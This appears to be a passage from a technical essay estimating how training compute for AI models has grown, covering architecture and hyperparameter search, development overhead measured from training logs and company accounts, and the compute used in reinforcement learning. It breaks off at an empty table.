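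Developers seldom disclose training times for their largest models, which makes it hard to tell whether the trend has continued into 2026. Even the figure of about 100 days for GPT-4 is speculative, and *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 essay on limits to compute growth, had to assume three and a half months for Grok 3 and GPT-4.5. If Emberson and Edelman's trend has continued, the largest models released in October 2026 would have taken about seven months to train.

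### Replacing longer runs with more chips

If training time stopped growing while the number of chips and their speed kept growing at their median rates, compute would grow about 2.4-fold a year instead of 3.65-fold. Emberson and Edelman point out that developers could respond by adding chips faster. To make up the whole difference, developers would have to increase the number of chips about 2.6-fold a year, up from 1.69-fold.

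Recent growth in computing capacity suggests that training compute could keep growing at close to its earlier rate for a while without longer runs. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 24,000 A100 chips in 2022, and that the largest systems of 2024 had about 100,000 H100s. It expected a site in Abilene, Texas, to have 400,000 to 500,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in 2026. Across these systems, the combined top speed of the chips would grow about 3.5-fold a year, slightly less than the earlier growth in compute. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* gives a similar rate for the largest single data centre, whose capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

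But the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the computing power used for one run kept growing faster than that, a single run would use a growing share of the world's supply. Cost is another limit. *Slowdown After 2028* puts the Abilene site at $22–28 billion and estimates that continuing the trend would require a system costing about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Once budgets stopped rising, compute would grow only as fast as computing power per dollar, about 1.4-fold a year.

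Using more chips to finish a run in fewer days also requires more power. In its 2024 analysis of scaling to 2030, Epoch AI estimated that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need about 6 gigawatts, assuming that training time tripled. Without that increase, the same calculation gives about 17 gigawatts. Epoch AI thought a single site could have 2 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, so a developer would probably have to spread such a run over several sites.

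Even with unlimited chips and power, a training run would take some minimum time, because each update to the weights has to wait for the one before. Extra chips can process more examples per update, but beyond a certain batch size this improves each update very little. Epoch AI estimated that these delays would cap training runs at somewhere between 3 × 10^30 and 10^32 FLOP. The lower figure is about 6,000 times its estimate of Grok 4's training compute, so cost and electricity are likely to limit developers first.

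## Architecture and hyperparameter search

Laboratories can also use extra chips to train many networks and keep the best one. Google did this in its 2016 architecture search, which used about 4,000 times AlexNet's training compute.

### How Neural Architecture Search worked

In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) used one neural network, the controller, to design others. They described a design as a list of choices, such as the height, width and number of filters in each layer. For each choice in turn, the controller gave every option a probability. The program drew an option at random using these probabilities and fed it back to the controller before the next choice.

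The program then built the network, trained it for 50 epochs on 45,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and measured its accuracy on 5,000 other photographs. The reward was the cube of the best accuracy from the last five epochs. Cubing exaggerates the differences between good networks. For example, accuracies of 94 and 95 per cent give rewards of 0.831 and 0.857. OpenAI's estimate assumed 50,000 training photographs instead of 45,000, which makes it about a tenth too high on this point.

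An ordinary backward pass can't train the controller on this reward, because accuracy has no slope with respect to a choice such as 36 filters instead of 24. Zoph and Le used reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error, and adjusted the controller's parameters in the direction

(1/m) Σ_k (R_k − b) Σ_t ∇ log P(a_t)

m is the number of networks in a batch, R_k is the reward of network k, b is a moving average of earlier rewards, and P(a_t) is the probability the controller assigned to its choice at step t. When a network's reward exceeded this average, the controller became more likely to repeat the choices that produced the network.

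The search trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time, each on its own GPU. It started with six-layer networks and made them two layers deeper after every 1,600 networks.

The best design found by the search had 39 layers and misclassified 4.47 per cent of the test images. Zoph and Le then added 40 filters to every layer by hand, which raised the number of parameters from 7.1 million to 37.4 million and cut the error to 3.65 per cent, close to the 3.46 per cent of the best network designed by people. The final result therefore depended on enlarging the network as well as on the search.

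A second search, for a component of a language model, did better. It tested 15,000 of about 6 × 10^16 possible designs, and the resulting model reached a perplexity of 62.4 on a standard collection of news text, compared with 66.0 for the previous best model. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words that would give the same uncertainty about the next word, so lower is better.

*Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017) gives the length of the image search as 28 days, while the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) gives two weeks. The first figure is probably more reliable, because both researchers who ran the original search worked on that paper. The 28 days come to 22,400 GPU-days.

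### Cheaper searches

The follow-up search by Zoph and colleagues used 500 GPUs for four days, or 2,000 GPU-days, although these GPUs were faster than those in the earlier search. The researchers used CIFAR-10 to search for a small block of layers instead of a whole network, then stacked more copies of the best block to build a larger network, NASNet, for ImageNet. NASNet matched the best reported ImageNet accuracy, 82.7 per cent, with 23.8 billion multiply-adds per image instead of 42.3 billion. Search can therefore reduce the compute a model later needs per example.

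Google's *MnasNet* (2018) searched for networks that run quickly on phones. Its reward was

accuracy × (latency / target)^−0.07

where latency is the measured time to process one image on a phone. With this exponent, a network that takes twice as long must be about 5 per cent more accurate, in relative terms, to earn the same reward. The search tried about 8,000 networks directly on ImageNet, but trained each for only five epochs. It trained just 15 of them in full.

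The search took 4.5 days on 64 of Google's TPU v2 devices. If the average candidate needed as many operations per image as the main published model, the search used about 9 × 10^19 FLOP. That is around 180 times AlexNet's training compute and less than a twentieth of the compute used in the 2016 search.

Weight sharing also saves compute. Researchers train one large network, a supernet, that contains every candidate. They can then test a candidate with the shared weights instead of training it from scratch. The expression E × D × H doesn't describe this method well, because thousands of trials no longer mean thousands of training runs. Shared weights also make comparisons between candidates less fair. Xie, Su and colleagues (2022) point out in *ScaleNet* that choosing parts of the supernet at random trains medium-sized candidates more than small or large ones.

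EfficientNet, which Tan and Le published in 2019, avoided a separate search for every size of model. They found a good small network and then enlarged it by increasing its depth, its width and the resolution of its images together, in proportions they chose with a small grid search. The operations per image grow roughly as

depth × width² × resolution²

so doubling the depth doubles them, while doubling the width or the resolution quadruples them. Xie and colleagues object that the best small network isn't necessarily the best one to enlarge. They searched for the network and the proportions together, and report at least 2.5 times less search time than the methods they compared.

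| Model | Designed by | ImageNet accuracy | Multiply-adds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | people | 72.0% | 300 million |
| MobileNetV2, enlarged | people | 74.7% | 585 million |
| NASNet-A, mobile version | search | 74.0% | 564 million |
| MnasNet-A1 | search | 75.2% | 312 million |
| EfficientNet-B0 | search | 76.3% | 390 million |
| ScaleNet-S0 | search | 77.5% | 350 million |

EfficientNet-B0 needs about half as many multiply-adds per image as AlexNet. The next larger version, EfficientNet-B1, reaches 78.8 per cent top-1 accuracy on ImageNet with 700 million multiply-adds per image.

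### The cost of the Evolved Transformer

The best-known estimate of the emissions and cost of a search was far too high. In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) estimated that Google's search for the Evolved Transformer, an improved version of the Transformer, emitted 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of carbon dioxide. That is about as much as five American cars emit over their lifetimes, including fuel. They estimated that renting the GPUs would have cost between $0.9 million and $3.2 million. The search improved the best English–German translation score by just 0.1 points on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches human ones.

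*Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson et al., 2021), co-written by the researchers who ran the search, corrected the figure to 3.2 tonnes. The search tested small versions of the Transformer, which needed 2.3 times less computation per step than the large version Strubell and colleagues had assumed, and it used batches an eighth of the size. Together these differences made their estimate about 19 times too high. Google's more efficient chips and data centre account for the rest of the 88-fold gap.

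Only the factor of 19 matters for training compute, because better cooling saves electricity without changing the number of operations. Strubell and colleagues had also estimated that the search would take 32,623 chip-hours on Google's own chips and cost $44,000 to $147,000. That estimate was nearly right because they had based it on the running time of the small version.

The search ran for 6.8 days on 200 chips and used 2.9 × 10^21 FLOP, about 400 times the training compute of the original large Transformer and 1.5 times OpenAI's count for the 2016 search. The program stopped training more than 13,000 of the 15,000 candidates when they failed an early test. This cut the number of training steps to 979 million, from the 3.6 billion needed to train every candidate to the end.

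Patterson and colleagues also objected to adding the emissions of a search to those of a single model, because developers can reuse the design, as Google did for its chatbot Meena. They calculated that the better design saved 48.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide in training Meena, about 15 times what the search emitted. This estimate seems generous, because the Evolved Transformer was only about 1.3 times as fast as the original at the same quality. That speedup would save about 29 tonnes, which is still nine times the search's emissions.

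A later search found Primer, a design that matched the original Transformer's quality at 4.2 times the speed, according to *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022). Such gains must come from changing how the layers work, since Kaplan and colleagues had found that a Transformer's proportions hardly affect its loss.

### Why returns to more trials fall

Trying ten times as many settings costs ten times as much but adds less each time. Suppose that the results of n independent trials follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The expected best result is

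μ + σ × ∫ x × n × φ(x) × Φ(x)^(n−1) dx

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(x) the probability of a result below x. The product inside the integral is the density of the largest of n results, since one of the n trials must land at x and all the others below it.

| Number of trials | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
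|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.73 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.61 |

If accuracy varied between networks with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, the best of 100 networks would be about 1.25 points above average. Training another 9,900 networks would raise the best to about 1.9 points above average.

Real results needn't be normally distributed. Accuracy can't exceed 100 per cent, for instance, so the gains from extra trials can shrink faster than in the table. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) calculated the expected best result directly from the results of real tuning runs. On one task, sorting film reviews into five classes, a simple statistical model had higher expected accuracy than a neural network with up to about ten trials, but the neural network did better with more. Which method looks best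 can therefore depend on how much compute is used for tuning.

Part of the apparent gain from search is also luck. Training with the same settings gives slightly different results each time, so the best of many trials usually looks better than it is. Fetterman, Kitanidis and colleagues (2023) dealt with this in *Tune As You Scale* by regularly repeating the most promising trials.

A search that learns from earlier trials can do better than random search. Zoph and Le's controller clearly outperformed random choices, but in the NASNet search the advantage was smaller, at just over 1 percentage point of accuracy for the best network. Zoph and colleagues concluded that they had chosen such a good set of possible designs that even random search did reasonably well. Some of the credit for these searches therefore belongs to the people who decided what the controller could choose from.

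Most researchers run few trials. Fetterman and colleagues cite an informal survey in which under a third of respondents used more than 25, and nearly half tuned by hand. The best of 25 random trials is expected to be about 2 standard deviations above the mean, compared with about 4 for the best of 10,000. Careful tuning can still help when the usual settings are poor. Fetterman and colleagues tuned 13 settings of a standard reinforcement-learning method on a set of video games, and matched the previous best results in a quarter of the training time.

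### Tuning small models instead of large ones

Even ten full trials would be a bad use of compute for the largest language models. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a single run with ten times Chinchilla's compute would lower the loss by about 0.05. Tuning would have to lower the loss by more than that to justify ten runs, and it would probably do so only if the original settings were badly wrong. The runs would also take months, so developers choose settings on small models.

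They can't simply copy the settings, because the best values change with scale. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ArchSpace*, measured how for two current designs. For one based on the Chinese model Qwen3.5, they found

best learning rate ∝ E^−0.41 × D^−0.15

best batch size ∝ E^−0.05 × D^0.49

where E is the compute per token and D the number of training tokens. If both grow tenfold, the best learning rate falls to about 28 per cent of its old value and the best batch size rises 2.7-fold. A laboratory that kept the old learning rate through three such steps would end up with one nearly 50 times too high.

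µTransfer is a method that changes the network's set-up so that the best settings stay nearly the same as it gets wider. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *μpscaling Small Models*, describe a way of widening networks that helps explain the idea. Suppose that someone replaces every neuron in the middle layers with k identical copies. Each neuron in the next layer then receives k times as many inputs, so dividing the weights between these layers by k leaves its total input unchanged. The learning rate needs a similar correction. With Adam, a widely used optimizer, each weight changes by roughly the learning rate at every step, however large or small the gradient is. Since k times as many changes now add up, the learning rate for these weights must also be k times lower. With matching corrections to the other layers, the wide network gives the same outputs as the narrow one throughout training.

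The neurons in a wide network need different starting weights, because identical copies would be useless in practice. But much the same scaling rules as for identical copies keep the size of the updates under control, so researchers can tune hyperparameters on a narrow network and use them on a wide one.

In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) tuned a 40-million-parameter model, transferred the settings to the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, and got better results than OpenAI had published for that size. Tuning took 7 per cent as much compute as training the large model. On a log scale, a factor of 1.07 is only about half a per cent of the 600,000-fold growth from AlexNet to GPT-3.

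The theory behind µTransfer applies to very wide networks, but a larger model usually also has more layers and trains on more tokens. Ma and colleagues extended the theory to a large model that starts from the weights of a trained smaller one, but only for changes in width, and left depth to later work.

Fitted rules are also only approximate. Wang and colleagues fitted theirs to runs of 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP, then used them to train 1-billion-parameter models on about 150 billion tokens, which takes roughly 10^21 FLOP. The predicted learning rate and batch size differed from the best ones they measured, so they had to search again around the predictions.

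Fortunately, small errors do little harm. Wang and colleagues express the extra loss from a wrong learning rate, when the batch size is right, as

2h × [cosh(ln(η/η*)) − 1]

where η is the learning rate used, η* the best one, and h a number that falls as the model and its training data grow. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 150 billion tokens, their fit gives h ≈ 0.0065. A learning rate twice or half the best value then adds only about 0.003 to the loss. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, about 5 per cent more training tokens would make up for that, although the comparison is rough because the two studies used different data. A fourfold error adds about 0.015. Transfer therefore doesn't need to find the exact optimum to save most of the cost of tuning.

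### Ladders of small runs

Developers choose between architectures by training each design at several small compute budgets, fitting a curve to the losses, and comparing the curves rather than a single model of each design. Results from the lowest budgets alone can mislead, because a change that helps a small model may not help a large one.

Wang and colleagues propose a ladder of five compute budgets, from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP. The compute needed to test one design depends on what the researcher tunes at each budget. The compute figures in the table are based on those budgets, four to six model sizes, and a grid of four learning rates by four batch sizes.

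| What the researcher tunes | Runs | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (settings come from an earlier design) | 5 | 1.4 × 10^20 |
| Model size | 20–30 | 6–9 × 10^20 |
| Model size, learning rate and batch size | 320–480 | 0.9–1.4 × 10^22 |

Testing a single idea with full tuning takes three to five times as much compute as the whole search for the Evolved Transformer. That is still less than 0.003 per cent of the estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4's final run. Reusing old settings reduces the compute for the test by a factor of about 60 to 100, but it may underestimate a design that needs different settings.

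The ladder also can't show whether an improvement lasts, so Wang and colleagues follow it with the longer runs at 1 billion parameters. They compare models only at the end of each training stage, because the models' ranking can reverse as the learning rate declines.

### Search by AI agents

AI agents, meaning here language models that write code and run experiments with little supervision, could replace the controller. An agent can propose any change that it can program, whereas the 2016 controller could only choose from a fixed list of options. An agent can also use the results of earlier experiments to choose later ones, so the returns to additional trials may fall more slowly than in the table for random trials.

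Agents could increase the compute used for search again by proposing more ideas than people have time to test. The ladder allows a rough estimate of the increase, not a measurement. Testing 1,000 ideas with no new tuning would take 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, less than half of GPT-3's training compute. With full tuning, it would take about 10^25 FLOP, between a quarter and a third of the training compute for Llama 3.1 405B. Even that would be only 2 or 3 per cent of a final training run on the scale of Grok 4.

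The total would be much higher if agents tested their ideas on larger models, since it rises in proportion to the compute used for each run. Using ten times as much compute at every step of the ladder would bring the fully tuned search to about 10^26 FLOP, a fifth or more of Grok 4's training compute. These figures exclude the compute that the agents use to write code and study the results.

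## Compute spent on experiments before the final run

Searching for good designs and settings is only part of what a laboratory does besides its final training run. It also debugs code, compares mixtures of training data and abandons runs that go wrong. A few developers have measured this development compute, and others have disclosed enough for outsiders to estimate it. The published percentages are shares of different totals, so it helps to convert them all into one overhead factor:

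k = all compute spent on a model / compute of its final run

The ratio k is the compute used for development and the final run together, divided by the compute used for the final run alone. It is 10 if the final run takes a tenth of all compute, and 1.5 if development takes half as much compute as the final run. In the formula E × D × H, k can replace H. Each small experiment then counts as a fraction of a full run.

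### Measurements from training logs

The most detailed measurement is of Moshi, a 7-billion-parameter model from the French laboratory Kyutai that listens and speaks in real time. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) uses Kyutai's logs of 3,534 training runs over nine months. It multiplies the duration of each run by the number of GPUs used and sorts the runs by purpose. The whole project took about 3 million GPU-hours.

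| Purpose | Share of GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Designing and tuning the models | 71% |
| Ablations and safety tests | 11% |
| Failed runs | 10% |
| Debugging | 3.9% |
| Final runs | under 4% |

An ablation is a run with one part of the model changed or removed, to find out how much that part matters. Kyutai ran most of its ablations after finishing the main model, partly as evidence for its paper. Development compute therefore includes some work done after the final run.

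Summed across Moshi's parts, the final runs took about 3.8 per cent of the project's compute, so k, the ratio of total compute to final-run compute, is about 26. The number of runs would be a very poor guide to k, because compute varied widely between runs. Failed runs made up 42 per cent of the logged runs but took only a tenth of the compute, because Kyutai cancelled most of them quickly. Nineteen runs, about one in 200, took 30 per cent of the compute.

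The overhead also varied widely between the parts. Kyutai supplied only totals, not logs of individual runs, for Helium, the text model it used as the starting point for Moshi's main model.

| Part of Moshi | Final run as share of its total | k |
|---|---|---|
| Helium, the text model | 15.5% | 6.5 |
| Main model, pretraining on speech | 3.9% | 26 |
| Main model, post-training on dialogue | 0.9% | about 110 |
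| Generator of synthetic speech, post-training | 10.6% | 9 |
| Tokenizer for sound | 0.9% | about 110 |

The main model took about 40 times as much compute as its final runs, including early experiments with other designs. López-Rauhut and colleagues attribute the difference from Helium to the speech model's novelty. Developers of text models can draw on years of published results and test ideas on small models, while Kyutai had to work out much of the speech model at full scale. The speech generator, a variant of the main model that Kyutai built afterwards, supports this explanation because the same kind of training stage needed far less experimentation the second time.

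But any such account can understate a model's overhead by leaving out research done for other projects. The generator's overhead was low because Kyutai had already done the research and logged it under the main model. An established laboratory benefits in the same way from its earlier projects. Kyutai was a new laboratory with no earlier projects to draw on, so Moshi's accounts cover more of the research behind the model than most would.

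The Allen Institute for AI has published two measurements of its OLMo language models. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements of GPU power use for models with up to 13 billion parameters. The 813 development runs used 459 megawatt-hours of electricity, and final training used 913. Development therefore used about 50 per cent as much electricity as final training, which is the figure in the paper's summary, and a third of the combined total. This makes k about 1.5.

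Even this value of k depends on which training runs count as final. The 913 megawatt-hours include about 84 for models that the institute trained for internal experiments and never released. Counting those 84 as development would raise k to about 1.7.

The later measurement is of Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that development took 6.85 million of 8.34 million GPU-hours, or 82.2 per cent. Unlike the earlier percentage, this one is a share of the total, and k is 5.6. The total excludes the generation of synthetic training data, which ran on different chips.

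Morrison, Smith and Strubell describe this as a rise from about 50 per cent of total compute, which misstates the earlier result and understates the increase. Measured in electricity, development's share rose from 33 to 81 per cent and k rose from 1.5 to about 5.2. Measured in GPU-hours, the share rose from 41 to 82 per cent and k rose from 1.7 to 5.6.

| Stage of Olmo 3 | GPU-hours | Development share | k |
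|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4.07 million | 68.5% | 3.2 |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 2.48 million | 97.5% | 40 |
| Fine-tuning on examples and preferences | 0.37 million | 93.7% | 16 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.41 million | 91.9% | 12 |
| All stages | 8.34 million | 82.2% | 5.6 |

Mid-training is a short stage after pretraining in which a model learns from carefully selected text. The institute used 2.4 million GPU-hours to find a recipe for this stage and about 62,000 for the final runs.

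According to Morrison, Smith and Strubell, the overhead grew because the newer models go through more stages, each of which needs its own experiments. Their figures support this only in part, since development would still have taken 79.5 per cent of the compute without the last two kinds of training in the table. The earlier OLMo models had already gone through pretraining and mid-training, so most of the increase must come from heavier experimentation in those existing stages.

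López-Rauhut and colleagues cite a final-run share of 31 per cent for the language model BLOOM, so k is 3.2. That figure covers only work on the cluster used for the final run, so the true overhead was probably higher.

### Estimates from company accounts

Large companies don't publish their training logs, but some have disclosed what they spend on compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares such figures with estimates of what the companies' final runs cost. The accounts of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, became public when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

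| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4 |
| MiniMax | Oct 2024–Sept 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 |
| Z.ai | July 2024–June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 8.1 |

R&D compute here covers the final runs and all other research and development, but not serving customers. For MiniMax and Z.ai, Denain and Wu matched each period to the models released in a period starting and ending one quarter later, since companies pay for training before they release a model. They then converted each model's estimated training compute into money:

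cost = FLOP / (top speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

The 3,600 converts the top speed from operations per second to operations per hour. For most models, the calculation used the top speed of Nvidia's H800, 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second. At 25 per cent utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take 1.1 million GPU-hours and cost about $2.2 million.

Neither utilisation nor price is known exactly, so Denain and Wu allowed 15 to 35 per cent utilisation for ordinary training and a price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. The same run costs $1.2 million at 35 per cent and $1.50, and $5.6 million at 15 per cent and $3. They calculated the total 50,000 times with values drawn at random from such ranges, using the same draw of price and utilisation for all models. Independent draws would let the errors partly cancel out and make the total look more certain than it is.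 For reinforcement learning they assumed lower utilisation, but their article gives the range as 5 to 20 per cent in one place and 1 to 10 per cent in another.

MiniMax's share for final runs is especially uncertain because the company did not disclose the training compute of Hailuo 02, a video model. Denain and Wu estimated that training it cost $18 million, with a 90 per cent interval of $5 million to $51 million. The upper end would be more than a third of MiniMax's R&D compute spending. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers the share to 12.2 per cent, with an interval of 6.4 to 23.5 per cent. This understates the share for the other models, because the total still includes the research on Hailuo.

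The spending totals appear too low. Epoch AI's breakdown of company expenses puts MiniMax's R&D compute at $142 million for the first nine months of 2025. If that is right, full-year spending was higher than $141 million, and the share for final runs was lower than 22.6 per cent. Z.ai's total covers only computing services from outside suppliers, not research on its own hardware, so its final runs also look like a larger share than they were.

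OpenAI's figures come from documents for investors that journalists saw in 2024, and they include projections for the last quarter of that year. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute "amortized" over several years, meaning that the accounts spread the cost over those years. Epoch AI assumed a two-year period, so it counted $2 billion of research spending in 2024. A three-year period would bring the total for training and research compute to $6 billion and lower the final runs' share to 8 per cent. Counting only the $1 billion for research would raise the share to 12 per cent.

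GPT-4.5 probably accounted for most of OpenAI's spending on final runs. Epoch AI estimated that its run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric midpoints of these ranges give a cost of about $390 million, out of roughly $480 million for all the final runs. But the cost ranges from $130 million using the low ends to $1.2 billion using the high ends, so a k of 10 for OpenAI could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

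Companies behind the frontier may need fewer experiments because they can learn from what the leaders have already tried. Denain and Wu found that this prediction held for MiniMax but not for Z.ai. The comparison is inconclusive because it covers only three companies and the margins of error are wide.

### From spending to operations

A dollar or a GPU-hour spent on experiments usually yields fewer operations than one spent on a final run. Experimental code is less efficient, and chips stand idle between runs or while someone looks for a bug. If experiments reach a fraction u of the final run's utilisation, and the chips cost the same, the overhead in operations is

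k_FLOP = 1 + u × (k − 1)

If OpenAI's experiments ran at half the utilisation of its final runs, its k, which is 10.4 measured by spending, would be 5.7 measured by FLOP. The final runs would then account for about 18 per cent of the FLOP, compared with 9.6 per cent of the spending.

Nobody outside these companies knows u, and GPU-hours from training logs have the same weakness. For Olmo 3, development took 82.2 per cent of the GPU-hours and 80.9 per cent of the GPUs' electricity, so a GPU drew on average about 8 per cent less power in development than in the final runs. Power is only a rough guide to operations, but the small difference suggests that u was not far below 1 for Olmo 3. It may be higher or lower at companies that run many more experiments at once.

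### What stock-market filings add

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Of this, $2.38 billion went to serving customers. Tom's Hardware estimated that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

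We can't calculate k from this, because the $5.93 billion combines final runs with everything else. Internal use also makes the total harder to interpret. According to Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Anthropic's own use of Claude, valued at customer prices, has been worth more each month since April 2026 than its staff costs, excluding pay in shares. Some of that use is research, such as running experiments, and some is ordinary office work.

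Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) proposes that developers publish three measures, including compute allocation. Anthropic estimated that in one week in July, safety work used about 6 per cent of its AI research and development compute and AI-driven research used about 12 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. These categories describe the subject of the work or who led it, so they don't separate experiments from final runs.

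### How much of development is hyperparameter search

In the original formula, H counts only hyperparameter experiments, a narrower category than development compute. Kyutai's logs come closest to separating these experiments from other development work. Designing and tuning took 71 per cent of Moshi's compute, and early experiments with designs very different from the final one took 25 per cent. If the 71 per cent includes all of those early experiments, work on settled designs took about 46 per cent of the total, which still covers changes to the training method as well as the choice of settings.

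For Olmo 3, development in mid-training and data mixing took 29 per cent of all compute, much of it to compare data recipes. Other development work took 53 per cent, but that figure combines tuning with failed runs and ablations. Company accounts are even less informative, since their R&D compute can also include basic research, synthetic data and models that are never released.

Experiments are easier to separate from the final run in a small project from the 2010s. Strubell and colleagues, who also estimated the compute used in Google's architecture search, reported the compute behind a language-analysis model of their own. Training it once took 120 GPU-hours, and one round of tuning took 24 runs, or 2,880 GPU-hours. The whole project trained 4,789 models and used about 240,000 GPU-hours. Relative to one training run, k was therefore 24 for a single round of tuning and about 2,000 for the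 project.

No developer could afford that ratio for a large model. With k at 2,000, GPT-4.5 would have cost about $780 billion to develop. Developers of large models do most of their tuning on small ones, and with methods such as µTransfer this tuning can take only a few per cent as much compute as the final run. Hyperparameter search in the narrow sense may therefore be a fairly small part of what the largest developers spend on R&D, although their accounts aren't enough to confirm this.

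### The effect on growth since 2012

Development adds to the growth in compute only as far as k has risen since 2012:

growth in all compute = growth in final-run compute × (k now / k in 2012)

Let k be the total compute used to develop a model, including the final run, divided by the compute used in the final run alone. If k was 10 in 2012 and is 10 now, development compute has grown as fast as final-run compute, and including it doesn't change the growth estimate. If AlexNet had no development overhead, k was 1 in 2012, and a k of 10 now would add one order of magnitude to the growth in final-run compute.

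Developing AlexNet took more compute than its final training run. "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", the paper that introduced it, does not report how many networks were trained, but it describes several comparisons that required additional ones, such as a version with half as many filters that ran on one GPU. The researchers also used a validation set to choose some of the settings, and lowered the learning rate by hand when the error stopped improving. Their winning contest entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which they had first trained on a larger collection of about 15 million images. The usual figure for AlexNet's training compute covers only one network, so k was at least 7, before counting failed runs or discarded designs.

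The total compute spent on experiments is unknown because researchers at the time had little reason to record it. Papers described the network that worked, and a failed run on a graphics card in a university office generated no bill. Even now, the Moshi study was possible only because Kyutai had kept its logs and shared them.

At five or six days per run, one pair of GPUs could have completed about 66 AlexNet training runs in a year. The Toronto group may have run more experiments than that if it had more cards or stopped many runs early.

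The table shows how much counting development compute would add to the growth from AlexNet to Grok 4 under different assumptions. Final-run compute alone grew by nine orders of magnitude. Grok 4's development overhead is unknown, so the present-day values come from other developers.

| k in 2012 | k now | Orders of magnitude added | Log share of total growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 (OpenAI, if experiments ran at half the utilisation) | 0.8 | 8% |
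| 1 | 10 (OpenAI, by spending) | 1.0 | 10% |
| 1 | 26 (Moshi) | 1.4 | 14% |
| 7 | 10 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 7 | 26 | 0.6 | 6% |
| 66 | 10 | −0.8 | −10% |

The rows with no overhead in 2012 give upper limits for each value of k today, but they are unrealistic as estimates given the evidence in AlexNet's paper. With at least seven networks in 2012, development probably accounts for at most a few per cent of the growth, and its share could well be negative. Even if k at the largest developers were 100, development's log share would be only 11 per cent. The 2012 baseline for hyperparameter search alone is even less certain, because at least five of AlexNet's seven networks were used to improve the combined prediction rather than to find better settings.

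The overhead can still change considerably over shorter periods. It more than tripled between the two OLMo measurements, and it may have risen at OpenAI in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled that year while the share used for R&D fell from about three quarters to about half, so compute for R&D grew roughly threefold. Yet Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

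Over several years, though, companies' total compute has grown about as fast as the compute used in the largest training runs. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024, and *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) calculates that Anthropic's spending on compute has risen about fourfold a year since 2023. Frontier training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year. As long as these rates stay close and R&D keeps a steady share of the total, k can't rise for long.

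## Compute spent on generating training data and on reinforcement learning

Laboratories also use compute to run models that produce training data. AlphaGo Zero learned from games against itself. Similarly, language models now write many attempts at mathematics or programming problems, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Models also write ordinary text for themselves or other models to learn from. The compute spent generating data can grow without any change in the amount of text a model trains on, and the formula E × D × H has no separate factor for it.

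### Reinforcement learning on a language model

For each problem, the model writes several attempts. A program checks the answers and gives each attempt a reward, usually 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. GRPO, a common method, then subtracts the average reward for the problem's attempts from each attempt's reward. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct attempts score 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. A training pass then makes the tokens in attempts with positive scores more likely and those in attempts with negative scores less likely.

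Generating a token takes one forward pass, or about 2N FLOP for a model with N active parameters. Training on the token takes about 6N FLOP, as in pretraining. Generating a token and training on it once therefore takes about 8N FLOP, a third more than training once on a token of human text.

Discarded attempts raise this figure. If all attempts at a problem earn the same reward, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from them. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used 16 attempts per problem and discarded all 16 when their rewards were identical. A problem that the model solves 90 per cent of the time yields 16 correct attempts in 19 per cent of cases (0.9^16), and at a success rate of 99 per cent this rises to 85 per cent. Khatri and colleagues therefore stopped using a problem once the model solved it at least 90 per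 cent of the time. Problems that the model almost never solves waste just as many attempts.

If a fraction f of the generated tokens goes into training, the compute for T training tokens is

C = N × T × (6 + 2/f)

| Fraction kept | Compute per token trained on | Share used for generation |
|---|---|---|
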